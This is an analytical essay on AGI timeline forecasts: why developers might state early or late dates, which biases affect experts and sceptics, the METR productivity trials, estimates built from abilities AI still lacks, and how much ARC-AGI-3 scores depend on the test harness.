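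If the clause had been the main reason for OpenAI's near dates, the company's leaders should have become more cautious after it ended in April 2026. Instead they became less cautious, as Altman made his forecast in August and Greg Brockman claimed in September that AGI had arrived. This is only rough evidence, because the models had also improved and the planned share offering gave OpenAI another reason to sound confident. But it suggests that the clause was at most a small part of the explanation.

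### Reasons to give a later date

Developers also have reasons to say AGI is further away. Politicians may regulate a company if they believe it will soon build AI smarter than humans, and most of the industry has resisted binding rules. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed Senate Bill 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the journalist Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers of AI, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm.

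Legal liability should also give developers a reason to state longer timelines. If a chief executive has said in public that her next model will outperform most people, an injured customer's lawyer can argue that she should have foreseen what it might do. Public fear gives developers another reason, particularly if they sell to cautious employers or want permission to build data centres. Researchers who lived through the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, have often preferred to sound sceptical to protect the field's reputation.

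These pressures vary between companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta earned their money from other products before the AI boom and could do well out of AI that never became general. OpenAI and Anthropic have much more to lose if AI doesn't become general. That may be why the heads of the larger companies were slower to predict AGI, but it may also be that people who expected AGI founded companies to build it. Overall, the incentives to state early dates are probably stronger at the specialised companies. We have no good way to measure how much stronger, and the two sets of pressures may not cancel out.

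### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Most AGI dates are close to cheap talk. Musk made a new forecast after his miss in 2025, and OpenAI's valuation kept rising after Altman's remark about agents proved only partly true. Speakers do lose some credibility when a date fails, but the loss appears small, and they can reduce it further by saying "could".

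A prediction can carry information even when the speaker has an incentive to make it. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. She thinks a company head would announce a near date 90% of the time if AGI really were near, and 60% of the time if it weren't, because he benefits from saying so. After hearing the announcement, she should raise her estimate from 50% to 60% (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30)). If she thinks he would say it 90% of the time in either case, she should stay at 50%. His incentives are a reason to give the announcement less weight, but not to conclude that AGI is further away than she thought before hearing it.

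A developer's spending ought to be better evidence of its beliefs than its public statements, because it loses money if it is wrong. In October 2025 OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of computing services from Microsoft, which would be reckless if its leaders privately expected AI to stall. But a company that expected AGI in 2040 might have signed the same contract if it expected millions of new customers before then, because computing power also runs chatbots and coding tools. And the people who promised AGI would not bear the whole loss if demand fell short, because much of the money comes from investors.

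Others can check revenue projections within a year or two. If a company beats one, it did not exaggerate the demand for its products, which is relevant to its honesty, but buying a coding assistant doesn't mean a customer expects AGI. OpenAI's financial expectations can be more revealing when compared with its leaders' statements. In late 2024, shortly before Altman wrote that the company knew how to build AGI, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder. A system that outperformed people at most valuable work would presumably be profitable soon after release. Either OpenAI's financial planners weren't counting on such a system before about 2028, or they expected the company to spend everything it earned on building the next one.

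Another clue is that OpenAI gave up possible savings in the April 2026 agreement. Under the old terms, it would have stopped accruing payments to Microsoft if AGI had been verified at the end of 2026. Under the new terms, it agreed to keep paying through 2030. If its negotiators shared the view Altman expressed four months later, they were giving up to four years of savings away. OpenAI got a lot in return, including the right to sell through other cloud companies and a cap on the payments. The Information put the cap at $38 billion in a report cited by GeekWire. Since the payments are 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue. The cap is therefore worth something only if the company expects more revenue than that by the end of 2030.

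Together, those terms suggest that OpenAI expected enormous sales and did not count on a panel agreeing about AGI in the next year or so. But OpenAI may have needed the freedom to sell elsewhere. The Irish Times reported that Microsoft had been considering legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion arrangement with Amazon. The new terms removed much of that problem.

"We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, adding that the company no longer had to fear that OpenAI would trigger the clause. A company that was sure AGI was decades away and trusted the expert panel to reject a premature claim would have given up little to remove that risk. So Microsoft either took AGI more seriously than Nadella's public remarks suggested or didn't trust the panel.

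An AGI date in a securities filing would be stronger evidence of what a company's executives believe than one given in an interview. Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States can be sued over misleading statements in the prospectus, and the legal protection for many corporate forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. OpenAI would therefore be taking a legal risk if it included a year for AGI in its prospectus. Omitting the year would be weak evidence of its executives' views, because any competent lawyer would advise leaving it out whatever they believed.

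### The calls to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 both Amodei and Altman called for slower development of the most capable models. This seems to count against the view that company heads talk about AGI only to sell it, since a slowdown would delay the product. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that month to work on safety and security. The Free Press Journal reported that OpenAI later said it did so "at a real competitive cost". In an essay of 30 November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence should exceed people, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

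The pause is better evidence than the essay because it gave rivals time to catch up. But the account of what OpenAI gave up by pausing is its own. A company can also pause for urgent security reasons, whatever it thinks about AGI.

Critics say the warnings also work as advertising, because saying that a product might escape human control implies that it is extraordinarily powerful. Hanna and Bender had argued a year earlier that the promise of endless abundance and the fear of a superintelligence that wipes people out belong to the same myth, and that listeners should ask what problems the speaker wants to cover up. OpenAI argues that common standards would protect cautious developers from less cautious ones, but such standards might also suit a leading company by making it harder for a company in second or third place to overtake it.

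The advertising theory does not easily explain who gives the warnings. If fear of AI were good advertising for it, the heads of the largest technology companies should have been using it for years. Instead, Zuckerberg called such fears "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He had no AI product to advertise then, although he was about to found a company that would need money and staff.

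His tone has changed more than once since. In 2023, as OpenAI's business grew, he said that he didn't think people would go extinct and that the world was heading for its best era yet. By late 2026 he was writing about the next four years with more reservations, even though the company was worth far more and hoped to sell shares to the public. The cheerful turn fits the incentives well but the later one less so, which makes it more likely that something he had seen worried him.

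Neither Amodei's nor Altman's call for a slowdown included a date for AGI. Someone who expects AGI in ten years might well want to slow down now if present models are already hard to control. The calls are therefore evidence that both men consider the technology powerful and dangerous, but only weak evidence that they believe their own timelines.

### Telling bias from belief

Private records would be the most direct evidence of whether executives believe the timelines they state. An executive who tells investors that AGI is three years away and tells her own board fifteen is lying to one of them. The Musk trial gave the public a rare view of private discussions about AGI. Altman testified that OpenAI's co-founders had refused to give Musk control of the for-profit company partly because no single person should control AGI, Michigan Public reported. This suggests they saw AGI as more than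 a sales pitch, since people don't usually fight over control of something they don't take seriously. But Altman was giving his account years later, in a case he wanted to win, and the dispute doesn't show when the co-founders expected AGI. An employee of a leading AI company told a journalist around 2023 that the founders' fears were usually genuine in private, but that doesn't show when they expected AGI either.

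If a speaker gave the same date in private and in public, that would rule out lying but not motivated reasoning. One way to check for motivated reasoning is to see whether the date changes when the speaker's interests change but the evidence about AI doesn't. If an executive leaves the industry, sells her shares and adds ten years to her estimate within a month, money was probably affecting her judgement. If she keeps the same date, she probably believed it for other reasons. Clear cases are rare because people often leave for reasons connected with how they think AI is going.

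A long record of forecasts would help reveal bias, even in a sincere forecaster, because her predicted dates would mostly be too early instead of being too early about as often as too late. The existing lists of company heads' correct and incorrect forecasts are too short and selective to show this.

AI companies could ask their staff each year for anonymous probability distributions over when AGI will arrive, and let an outsider publish the results. This would partly settle whether a company's stated timeline matches its employees' views. Ryan Greenblatt doubted that most of Anthropic's employees shared its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027. A survey in March 2025 would have shown whether he was right, and whether the researchers who worked on the models expected a later date than the people who wrote to the government.

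## Biases that need no financial motive

An anonymous survey would show whether staff at AI companies believe their leaders' dates. But even if they were all sincere and had no money at stake, they could still expect AGI too soon. One reason is that people who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to choose to work there.

In a hypothetical group of 300 people who know equally much about AI and differ only in temperament, 100 expect AGI in 10 years, 100 in 20 and 100 in 40. Half of those who say 10 years join AGI companies, along with a fifth of those who say 20 and a tenth of those who say 40. The companies then employ 80 people, 50 of whom expect AGI in 10 years. The median forecast is 20 years in the whole group but 10 inside the companies, even though nobody has lied or changed their mind. Founders are probably even more extreme, since starting an AGI company takes more confidence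 than joining one.

This argument comes from *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting. It applies to the extent that people rely on personal judgement. A date calculated from published data by a stated method is less exposed to this bias, though people still choose the method.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* allows a rough check. It sorts public predictions of human-level AI by who made them, and builds on a collection commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. The table covers predictions made since 2000. Each person's date is the year by which they implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to exist.

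| Group | People | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers fits the selection argument, but Katja Grace's *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (2015) gives two other explanations. AGI researchers may be too optimistic about their own projects, or they may know more because they are closer to the work. Grace considered what pattern each explanation would produce in the data, and all of them roughly fitted. AI Impacts therefore treats the gap of about two decades as an upper limit on the selection bias. The samples are tiny, and the optimists may still be right. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and Ord's of 2038 are both closer to the AGI researchers' 2033 than to the other researchers' 2051.

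### Which forecasts people hear

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to state their view publicly than people who expect it later. AI Impacts (2015) argues that people like to state opinions they think others don't share, and that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Record-keepers can add to this bias. Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029. An early version of the dataset of AI predictions listed Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

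Surveys avoid much of this bias because the researcher chooses whom to ask. AI Impacts compared surveys with public statements by similar people in seven cases. The survey median was later in about half the cases and roughly the same in the rest. The group estimates the overall difference at up to about a decade.

The gap may have been wider in the 1970s. In a 1973 survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie, the most common estimate of when computers would reach adult human intelligence was "More than 50 years", according to MIRI, which considers his sample more representative than most. That meant after 2023, a good forecast under most definitions of AGI. By contrast, all six public predictions from before 1980 in the AI Impacts dataset put human-level AI less than 30 years ahead.

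### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI*, the best-known study of old AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions came from MIRI's original collection, which goes back to the 1950s, and Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

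That comparison rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column identifying experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model or an argument, so the same person could appear on both sides of the comparison, as Kurzweil did. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

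Armstrong then counted the predictions again, this time by profession. Dates 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of predictions from AGI researchers, 47% from futurists, 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from everyone else. So the clustering remained after the correction, and it was strongest among the people keenest on AGI. But it was only a tendency, since these dates made up 36% of all predictions.

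If forecasters had been converging on the true date, later forecasts should have predicted a shorter wait. AI Impacts found no sign of this in its cleaned version of the data, which has 65 predictions. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years until the predicted date was only 0.13. However, most of the predictions date from the same twenty years, which is too short a period for a good test.

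A common explanation for the clustering is that a date about twenty years away makes the predictor's work sound relevant but can't be proved wrong during her career. This doesn't fit today's company heads, who will probably still be in charge when a date two years away passes. Their dates, though nearer, could still move later, just as Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI did between 2024 and 2026. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so the data didn't support the theory.

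### Planning one's own project

People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Armstrong and Sotala cite research suggesting that managers are often good at estimating a project's length as long as they aren't directly involved in it. The head of an AGI company is directly involved in its project. If the fallacy halves her estimate, she will predict 5 years for her own company but 10 for an equally good rival. Because AGI arrives when the first company builds it, her forecast for the world will also be 5 years.

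Armstrong and Sotala also note that people can schedule steady work fairly well but can't schedule new insights. A developer's date may be reasonable if AGI needs only more computing power and engineering. If AGI also needs an idea that nobody has had yet, a good record of delivering models on time doesn't make the date much more reliable.

Experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right. AI companies find out within months whether a new model met their expectations, but nobody has had such feedback on a date for AGI. Six years after 352 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would reach 32 smaller milestones, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that their estimates had been about right overall. This is evidence that AI researchers aren't generally too optimistic, but they were forecasting the progress of the field rather than of their own projects.

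Staff at AI companies also spend their days seeing AI do what it does best, which is coding. A computer can often check whether a program works, so companies can train a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Wiblin adds that the companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill, partly because it sells well and partly because they want AI to help build its successors. A programmer who has watched AI take over most of her tasks in a year may expect the same to happen soon to lawyers and hospital managers. She could be right, but Wiblin counts the gap between clean work like coding and messier work among the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

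### How well people judge AI's help

Programmers can misjudge AI even in their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR in the first half of 2025. In the trial, 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks on software projects where they had an average of five years' experience. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result. In August 2025, METR began a follow-up with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial (METR, 2026).

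| Estimate or measurement | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the 2025 tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Measured in the 2025 trial | +19% (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%) |
| Measured in the follow-up, returning programmers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
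| Measured in the follow-up, new recruits | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Taking 20% less time is an uplift of 1.25 (1 / 0.80), while taking 19% more is an uplift of 0.84 (1 / 1.19). The programmers therefore overestimated their uplift by about 50%, even after finishing the work. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6), so they weren't bad at estimating in general. The machine-learning experts, who were further off, included people from leading AI companies.

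The slowdown may not apply in other settings. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and old, with more than a million lines of code on average. As Becker and colleagues point out, AI could still give a large speed-up on a small new project. METR (2025) considered the finding that people are bad at estimating AI's effect on their speed much more robust than the finding that AI slows them down.

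The follow-up suggests that AI had begun to help, but both confidence intervals include zero and METR calls the data unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some people refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks with the most to gain, which would make the measured speed-up too small. Such enthusiasts are likely to be common at AI companies, so the results are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up work there.

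Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold gain in output in March 2026, the same kind of estimate that METR's programmers got wrong. If the staff overestimated by the same proportion, their true gain was about 2.7-fold. This correction is crude because the staff had better tools and more practice than METR's programmers, and because Anthropic asked about output, whereas METR measured time on fixed tasks.

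In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt considered what a true fourfold gain would mean. Read straightforwardly, it would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI at all if every technical employee could do four hours' work in each hour without burning out. That would require AI to have taken over or sped up at least three-quarters of what these people used to do. Greenblatt wrote that he would "radically shorten" his timelines if the gain were real. But he found it unclear what Anthropic meant by a productivity uplift and how far the company endorsed the figure. METR's later estimate that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 80% faster makes a large uplift more believable, though it doesn't confirm a fourfold one.

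### When inside knowledge should win

The best counterargument is that developers know things outsiders don't. They use models before release, see whether the latest training runs are still on trend, and know which research ideas have worked. If Grace's expertise explanation is correct, AGI researchers give earlier dates because they learn about progress before everyone else, and correcting for their "bias" would discard good information.

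A forecast can be wrong because of a consistent bias or because of random error. Let b be an insider's bias and s the typical size of her random errors, and let B and S be the same quantities for an outsider. Judged by average squared error, the insider's forecasts are better when:

b² + s² < B² + S²

Suppose an outsider has no bias but is typically wrong by 10 years about AGI. An insider knows more, so her random error is only 6 years, but her estimates are also 9 years too early on average. If we measure overall error by adding the squares of random error and bias, the insider's is 117 and the outsider's is 100, so the outsider is the slightly better guide. For a question about next year's models, the outsider's random error might be 6 months, and the insider's 2 months with a bias of 3. The insider is then much more accurate, with an overall error of 13 against the outsider's 36. These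 numbers are invented, but they illustrate why inside knowledge should count for more over short periods. A company that is six months ahead of the public has seen half of the way to AGI if AGI is a year away, but only 5% if it is ten years away.

Even short-term forecasts have a mixed record. Amodei could see how much of Anthropic's code Claude was writing when he forecast 90% within six months, but he was wrong. Greenblatt, an outsider, underestimated how much AI would speed up Anthropic's progress in 2026.

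An insider's claim deserves more weight when people without her biases see the same evidence and agree. METR's review of Anthropic, which covered unreleased models, is a good reason to believe developers who say progress has sped up. It is a much weaker reason to believe their dates for AGI, because METR measured the current pace of progress but not how much more is needed to reach AGI.

### Sceptics under the same tests

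Selection affects sceptics too. If optimists leave universities for AGI companies, the people who remain will be too pessimistic on average. AI Impacts expects this effect to be smaller, because the group left behind is much larger than the group that leaves. That reasoning applies to a broad survey of AI researchers but not to a few famous critics, who may be as unrepresentative as the company heads. An extremely late forecast can also attract attention, and a critic who has doubted AI for twenty years risks her reputation by changing her mind.

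Professional forecasters may instead lack expertise in AI. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions, gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. According to 80,000 Hours, they lacked this expertise, and events have already falsified their predictions about the computing power used in training. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. The release of ChatGPT between the two forecasts probably explains some of the difference.

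Sceptics can also generalise from the wrong evidence. Anyone who still cites METR's 19% slowdown as a fact about AI today is relying on data on tools from early 2025, and on the finding that METR itself trusted less. A sceptic who predicts AGI in 2050 will also get even less feedback than a developer who predicts it in 2028, unless she also predicts what will happen before then.

The programmer Andrej Karpathy did get quick feedback. In October 2025 he called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He had changed his mind about coding, though not necessarily about AGI. Many people in the industry had shared his earlier doubts, often because they thought agents needed some missing ability, such as learning continuously from experience. As far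 as Wiblin could tell, the agents improved without any progress on those abilities.

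## Estimates from missing abilities

Karpathy defended his ten-year estimate by pointing to abilities that agents still lacked. A forecaster can turn such a list into a date for AGI by estimating how long each ability will take to develop and combining the times. How she combines them can affect the date as much as the estimates themselves.

Suppose a forecaster sees three gaps and expects them to take two, four and six years. If researchers can start on each gap only after closing the one before, AGI is 12 years away. If they can work on all three at once, it is 6 years away. These answers treat the estimates as exact. Suppose instead that each one is a median, and that each gap has a constant chance of closing in any year, whatever happens to the others. Both answers then move about three years later:

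| How the gaps close | If each takes exactly the expected time | If the expected times are medians |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 12 years | About 15 years |
| All at once | 6 years | About 9 years |

A gap can take far longer to close than expected, but not much less time, and AGI can't arrive until every gap is closed. After six years of work on all three gaps at once, their individual chances of being closed are 87.5%, 64.6% and 50%, so the chance that all three are closed is only 28%. AGI would arrive sooner if a single discovery closed several gaps, or later if the list left one out.

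Some missing abilities do have to be developed in order. In OpenAI's early days, Karpathy worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks the project was far too early, because such agents had to be built on good language models, which didn't exist yet.

### Reliability

Karpathy, who also led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave his estimate in October 2025 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He compared AI agents with an employee or an intern, and said the agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. He estimated that solving these problems would take about ten years.

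When Patel asked why it would take ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy gave no separate time for each gap. He had watched people make predictions about AI for about 15 years and thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he said. His estimate is a hunch based on experience, and the gaps he listed are reasons for it, but he did not calculate the ten years from them.

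Karpathy describes improving reliability as a "march of nines", in which raising a system's success rate from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as raising it from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. After a faultless ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, he thought self-driving was nearly finished. His team at Tesla later got through two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999%, which is four more nines, would take 7 to 10 years. Karpathy didn't do this calculation for AGI, but the result is close to his estimate of a decade.

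OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. If the odds of success keep multiplying at that rate, the agents will reach 90% in early 2028. Each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) will take about 15 months, which is faster than at Tesla but still puts 99.9% in the autumn of 2030. Two readings can't establish a trend, so this rough estimate only shows that the reliability gap could take years to close even if progress stays quick.

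Patel objected that self-driving took so long partly because the cars had to learn to see, whereas language models already start with a good deal of common sense. Karpathy wasn't sure how much they really have. He agreed that software is far easier to change than anything physical, but he thought mistakes in important software could do as much harm as mistakes on the road. His argument is weaker for work that can tolerate errors, such as first drafts, which an editor can still use if they are wrong one time in ten.

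Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents because he thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025 (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, 2026). He said they still needed human direction, judgement and taste (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*).

By October 2026, Karpathy was writing that the most advanced systems could do in weeks what had taken leading experts years. He guessed that only about 5,000 people had access to them, and Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as saying that "the majority of professionals still see only a modest uplift". IlSoftware.it's *Karpathy avverte* adds that he saw the clearest gains where people can state the goal and check the result. He doesn't seem to have replaced his ten-year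 estimate with a new date. That estimate runs to about 2035 and could still be right, but he misjudged how soon one of the main obstacles behind it would shrink.

### Learning on the job

Patel had already published his own estimate in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He thought the main gap was continual learning, the ability to get better at a job by doing it. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and choose clips for his podcast, and he rated their work five out of ten. Human editors improve because they notice small things and learn what he likes. A model may pick up some of his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends. He thought that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

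He gave two dates on which he would take an even bet:

- 2028 for AI that can do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week.
- 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a person does.

Patel based the first date on a comparison with language models. He thought computer use in 2025 was about where language had been with GPT-2, and OpenAI had taken four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He had less evidence for the second date. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but pointed out that seven years is a long time in AI, since GPT-1 had only just appeared seven years earlier.

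An *AI 2027* co-author replied that he and Patel almost agreed about taxes, which he expected AI to manage by early 2028. But he expected AI to learn on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel did. He argued that AI would be speeding up AI research by then, so the remaining gaps would close almost together. In the invented list, if closing the first gap took two years and then made research three times as fast, the other ten years' work would take a little over three years. AGI would be about five years away. That is sooner than if researchers had worked on all three gaps at once at the old speed, even though here the gaps close one after another.

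Ryan Greenblatt, whose median for dramatic effects from AI was also around 2032, disagreed with Patel about what was holding AI back. He thought AI learned badly from experience because it judged its own work poorly and needed too many examples, and that it was improving on both counts. But he didn't think poor learning was the obstacle for most useful tasks. Agents at the time often got confused and failed at programming jobs that would take a person three hours, long before a lack of learning could matter. Coding agents became much more useful over the following months without any solution to continual learning, which supported his view.

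Patel has done better at predicting progress in computer use. Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had told him to expect an agent that could do a person's taxes by the end of 2026. He said he would bet against it because models had few recordings of computer use to learn from and an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. With weeks left in the year, he looks right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of the tasks on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0. If doing the taxes took ten such tasks in a row and the agent could not repair a failure, it would finish the job 4% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it would need to succeed at each task about 99% of the time. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so 4% is too low, but a week's work still requires much more reliability than a short test.

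### World models and reasoning

Karpathy and Patel think developers can close the gaps by building on current models. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks they have chosen the wrong kind of model. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he explained why he considers large language models a dead end and why he had left Meta to work on "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model is an internal representation of a situation that lets a system predict what will happen next, including the effects of its own actions. In Paris in September, LeCun repeated that language models are not a viable route to human-like intelligence, according to *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (Alliancy, 2026). Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, while his own design, JEPA, learns to represent what the words describe.

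One of his arguments, described in Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, compares the data a language model reads with the data a child sees. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of roughly 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about 2 megabytes a second. The article puts the child's total at nearly 100 terabytes, though its figures multiply to about 115. So a small child has seen at least as much data as a leading model has read, and nearly all of it concerns the physical world.

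The comparison makes it plausible that text leaves something out, but it is weak evidence that the missing data are essential. Successive moments of vision are nearly identical, so a terabyte of it may teach less than a terabyte of text. Children born blind receive almost none of these data and still grow up with human intelligence. If LeCun is right, the date of AGI depends on how soon JEPA or some other design works, and we can't estimate that from the size of a child's visual input. His more recent remarks have been about danger. Forlini (2026) reported in October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he called Dario Amodei "deluded".

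Gary Marcus forecasts that AGI will not arrive this decade. He has long argued that more data won't fix poor reasoning about unfamiliar situations, and he wants developers to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He told an audience in October 2025 that the gains from larger models were running out, and cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as signs of this, R&D World reported. That evidence is weaker now, because models improved at least as fast over the following year. But Marcus can reply that the later gains came partly from the kind of system he had recommended.

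He made roughly that reply when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted reports that the model was "a genuine advance" and found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra built symbolic models of unfamiliar games. He wanted to know how robust this ability was, and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI knows enough about Astra's design to say whether it supports his theory or the developers' approach. Either way, a leading developer's system had shown, in at least one setting, an ability he had said for years was missing.

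### The ARC-AGI tests

That setting was ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests meant to measure what separates AI from AGI. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the series, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its tests therefore use puzzles that people can solve without training but that AI can't solve from memory.

Each ARC-AGI-2 task requires the solver to work out a rule from a few examples, shown as grids of coloured squares. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Entrants had to work within strict limits on computing power, so this score underestimated what the largest models could do.

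ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal and plan how to reach it. The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people need. The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what the model can remember.

| Player | Harness | Tasks | Score |
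|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | Unpublished | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Unpublished | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
| Average human tester (OpenAI's estimate) | None | Public | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Unpublished | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Unpublished | 99.9% |

OpenAI explained the jump from 13.3% to 38.3% in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The original harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old moves, as it does in its own products. The Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize now runs alongside its Standard harness, does the same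 for Astra. With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. The Next Web made the same mistake before pointing it out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The fair comparison is between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large gain from one model to the next. The harness matters almost as much, since Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

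Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings that the record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation. According to ARC Prize, Astra could simply remember its earlier thinking. Human players can too, so the higher score is a reasonable measure of what the model can do. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to pass with the Standard harness, which is also better for comparing companies.

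Astra also passed the ARC-AGI-3 test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* admits that the organisation, which designed the test, had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI. With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize tested roughly 500 members of the public and took the median among those who finished each level, so the comparison leaves out people who gave up.

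This showed that AI can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world by acting in it, which is the ability the test measured. It didn't show the wider ability that the test stood for. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that Astra's success doesn't make it AGI. Patel's gap also remains open, because an agent that learns a game within one session has not shown that it can learn an editor's job over six months. LeCun could add that modelling coloured squares falls far short of modelling a kitchen. But all of them now have to explain why the ability wouldn't carry over, whereas in the spring they could point out that AI lacked it.

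### Two objections to counting gaps

The speed of these results supports the objection that sceptics overestimate how long gaps take to close. The gap measured by ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months, and the one Karpathy complained about in coding agents lasted two. Wiblin recorded a video on why many experts had lengthened their timelines, but their views were already shifting back by the time he published it. Someone who sees what current methods fail to do can't know what fix another team will publish next month. On ARC-AGI-3, part of the fix was two settings that OpenAI already used in its own products.

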